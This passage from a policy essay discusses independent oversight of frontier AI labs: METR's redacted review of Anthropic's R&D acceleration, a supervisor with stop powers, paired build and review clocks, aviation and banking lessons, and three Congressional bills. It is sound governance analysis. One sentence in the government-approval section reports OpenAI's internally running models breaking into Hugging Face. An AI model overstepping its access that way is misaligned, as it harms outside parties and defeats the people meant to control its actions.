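Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as one of its first embedded evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that make the models. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the firm they evaluate, but that rule would not remove Accenture's conflict of interest.

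METR, the nonprofit that judged how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, took no payment for that work. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

#### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. This took just over half a year of one person's time, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

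METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differ. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

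METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it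 could and could not discuss.

This is less freedom from editorial control than Amodei had promised. Anthropic did let METR state its main conclusions freely, which matters more than any single number. But a company that chooses what to remove could, in principle, remove only the worrying evidence.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. Anthropic refused on December 4, though it accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair wrote back the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a committee that would keep the material private (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development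 at Anthropic*). Members of Parliament may find it harder than METR to protect or interpret such a document. A law could avoid such disputes by naming an expert public body entitled to the full version.

Redactions need not be this heavy. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also studied the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; xAI did not participate. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Meta's participation shows that a founder-controlled company can allow outside review when its leaders want to.

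### A supervisor who can stop a decision

An embedded evaluator who finds something alarming can publish it, but the training run may have finished by then. Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn evaluators into supervisors by giving them independent pay and the authority to order a stop. Participating laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body. The person with the authority to order a stop would not report to the chief executive and could use it only for a published list of the most dangerous decisions, such as very large training runs.

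The contract would have to specify how much evidence a stop requires and how long the stop lasts. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, with a fast appeal for the company. The supervisor would also record its decisions not to act, because a supervisor that never uses its powers can fail without anyone noticing.

#### What bank supervision teaches

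The model for further oversight is the bank supervisor, who may work inside a bank but is paid by the state or from a levy on the industry, so the bank cannot withhold that pay over a finding it dislikes. The supervisor can question the bank, then warn it, then issue an order, and finally revoke its licence.

Funding a supervisor through fees from several companies does not guarantee its independence. America's Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could sometimes switch regulators by changing its type of charter. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee found that the agency had identified more than 500 serious problems at the bank over five years without forcing it to fix them. If five AI companies split the cost of a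 supervisor equally, each would supply 20%, a larger share than Washington Mutual's.

Supervision can begin without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments, examined members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the association to do business. Investors, insurers, customers and suppliers of computing power could create a similar threat for AI companies by refusing to deal with any that are unsupervised.

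Even so, a founder could decline to sign the agreement, or withdraw when a stop threatened years of work. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that he could also restructure the company or move the work to another country. Cloud providers would have less leverage over SpaceX, which runs its own large data centres, than over a company that rents all its computing power. A founder who did sign could make the agreement ineffective by setting the triggers so high that no planned model would reach them.

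The first company to accept a stop would also be at a disadvantage while its competitors carried on. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore make the stops binding only once an agreed number of laboratories had signed the contract. They regard it as a way to build expertise until a law can cover the companies that refuse to sign.

### Two clocks for building and checking

A supervisor also needs time to find a problem before the next model replaces the one under review. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish two numbers for every new generation of model:

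- **Time to build** runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release.
- **Time to check** is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that it defined beforehand. The review covers what the model can do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

The company would also publish a rule stating what the reviewers must finish before the company takes the next important step. Without such a rule, people could see from the clocks that checking was falling behind, but no one would have to respond.

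In an invented example, a company spends six months building each of its first two models, and then AI helps it work twice as fast. It builds one model after another, and a single team reviews them in order, taking five months for each.

| Model | Months to build | Ready in month | Review ends in month | Months from ready to checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 17 | 5 |
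| C | 3 | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| E | 3 | 21 | 32 | 11 |

When E is ready, the team is still reviewing C and has not started on D. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished work review debt. The two clocks alone would understate this debt, because they would read three months and five months for each of C, D and E, while the queue grew by two months each time. An assessor should therefore ask for the dates as well as the durations.

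Suppose the company had promised not to release a model until the team had checked the previous one. C would come out two months late, D four and E six. The company could keep each delay to two months by hiring a second review team.

Managers could also cut the review to three months by leaving out the hardest tests, and the clocks would then match. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate both numbers "from the day they matter", for example by starting the building clock late or declaring a review complete when the reviewers did not understand the model. They want the supervisor to keep the clocks and the raw logs, and to publish any change in how it counts. Until there is a supervisor, the laboratory would keep its own clocks and admit that it did.

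They also warn against treating the ratio as a safety score. A long review can be worse than a short one, and nothing dangerous happens when the two numbers become equal. The numbers should appear alongside the reviewers' open questions and disagreements.

A controlling founder could publish both clocks faithfully and still rewrite the completion rule in month 14, just before it would have delayed model C. Only a contract or a law could hold the founder to the original rule.

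### Government approval before release

Under the strongest proposal, a company could not release an advanced model until a government agreed. The founder in the earlier example would have to wait for an answer, whereas if the government could only block releases, he could release his model on Monday unless an official acted by then.

The founder might still use the model inside the company unless the law also covered internal use. OpenAI's models were running internally when they broke into Hugging Face. The founder could also present a major change as a minor update that needed no new approval.

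#### What aviation teaches

The Federal Aviation Administration must approve every new airliner design in the United States, but it lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing chose and paid the employees who did these checks and could dismiss them. In 2020 Congress required the agency to approve each of these employees individually and prohibited managers from interfering with their work, although the manufacturer still pays them.

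It would be expensive for the agency to do all the checks itself. In 2019 its acting head told senators that this would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. An AI regulator would compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world, so it would probably delegate too. An approval law should therefore specify who chooses the checkers and who can dismiss them, or a founder could control the people whose evidence the government relies on.

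#### The three proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
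| Who proposed it | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Inspectors | Evaluations under the new regulator | Evaluations under the new regulator | Government evaluators inside the companies as well |
| Power to block | The government could block a dangerous model | The same, and an advanced model would need approval before release | The government could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
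| Other differences | No binding federal safety standards | | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, because the evaluators inside the company would answer to a government that could also stop a release. The MONITOR Act has the simplest way of dealing with a founder who wants to go ahead with a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, much would depend on how willing the regulator was to block a model without binding standards to cite.

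An assessor should closely read the rules on records in whichever bill moves forward. A regulator can study a model's test results without learning that the safety team objected, so the bill would need to require companies to keep records of their decisions and let inspectors read them.

Congress may be more receptive to AI oversight from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though the White House could still resist (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and the pace of development, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

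### Objections to stronger oversight

Evaluators could leak a laboratory's secrets or have them stolen. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information but treated both as near misses. To protect secrets, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, and they use code names, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Evaluators can also reduce the need to take secrets outside the laboratory by working on its own machines, as six METR employees do at Anthropic (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

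Delaying a model's release has a downside, especially if the model would help doctors or repair security flaws. A supervisor who is afraid of blame may keep asking for one more test. A deadline for each review would help, although a company could then send reviewers more documents than they can read and wait for the deadline to pass. The review period should therefore start only once the company has supplied everything on an agreed list. Publishing a governance map, by contrast, need not delay any model.

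Supervisors may also come to see things as the company does. The people who can evaluate a frontier model have often worked at an AI company or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor and the company. They accept that the supervisor will still depend on the company for access and for help interpreting what it sees.

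Once an outsider reads every decision record, lawyers may start writing them, and the careful records could reveal less than a hurried email would have. An embedded evaluator can compare the record with what staff remember and with earlier drafts, much as METR compared Anthropic's two risk reports. Keeping objectors' names confidential would also help by letting them write plainly.

The most serious objection to government approval is that it gives the state great power over a technology that may affect almost everything people do. Officials could delay a company because they disliked its politics or wanted to help its rival. Written criteria, public reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make such abuse harder, though a government could still pressure a company informally.

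Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough and proposes competing private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee. Developers that joined and met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. Because models can change almost every week, Ball would have these bodies examine the whole company. That would be a better way to learn who makes decisions than testing each model. Competition might lead the private bodies to offer lenient terms, a risk Ball recognises and includes safeguards against. Joining would be voluntary, so a founder who valued their freedom more than the legal protection could stay out.
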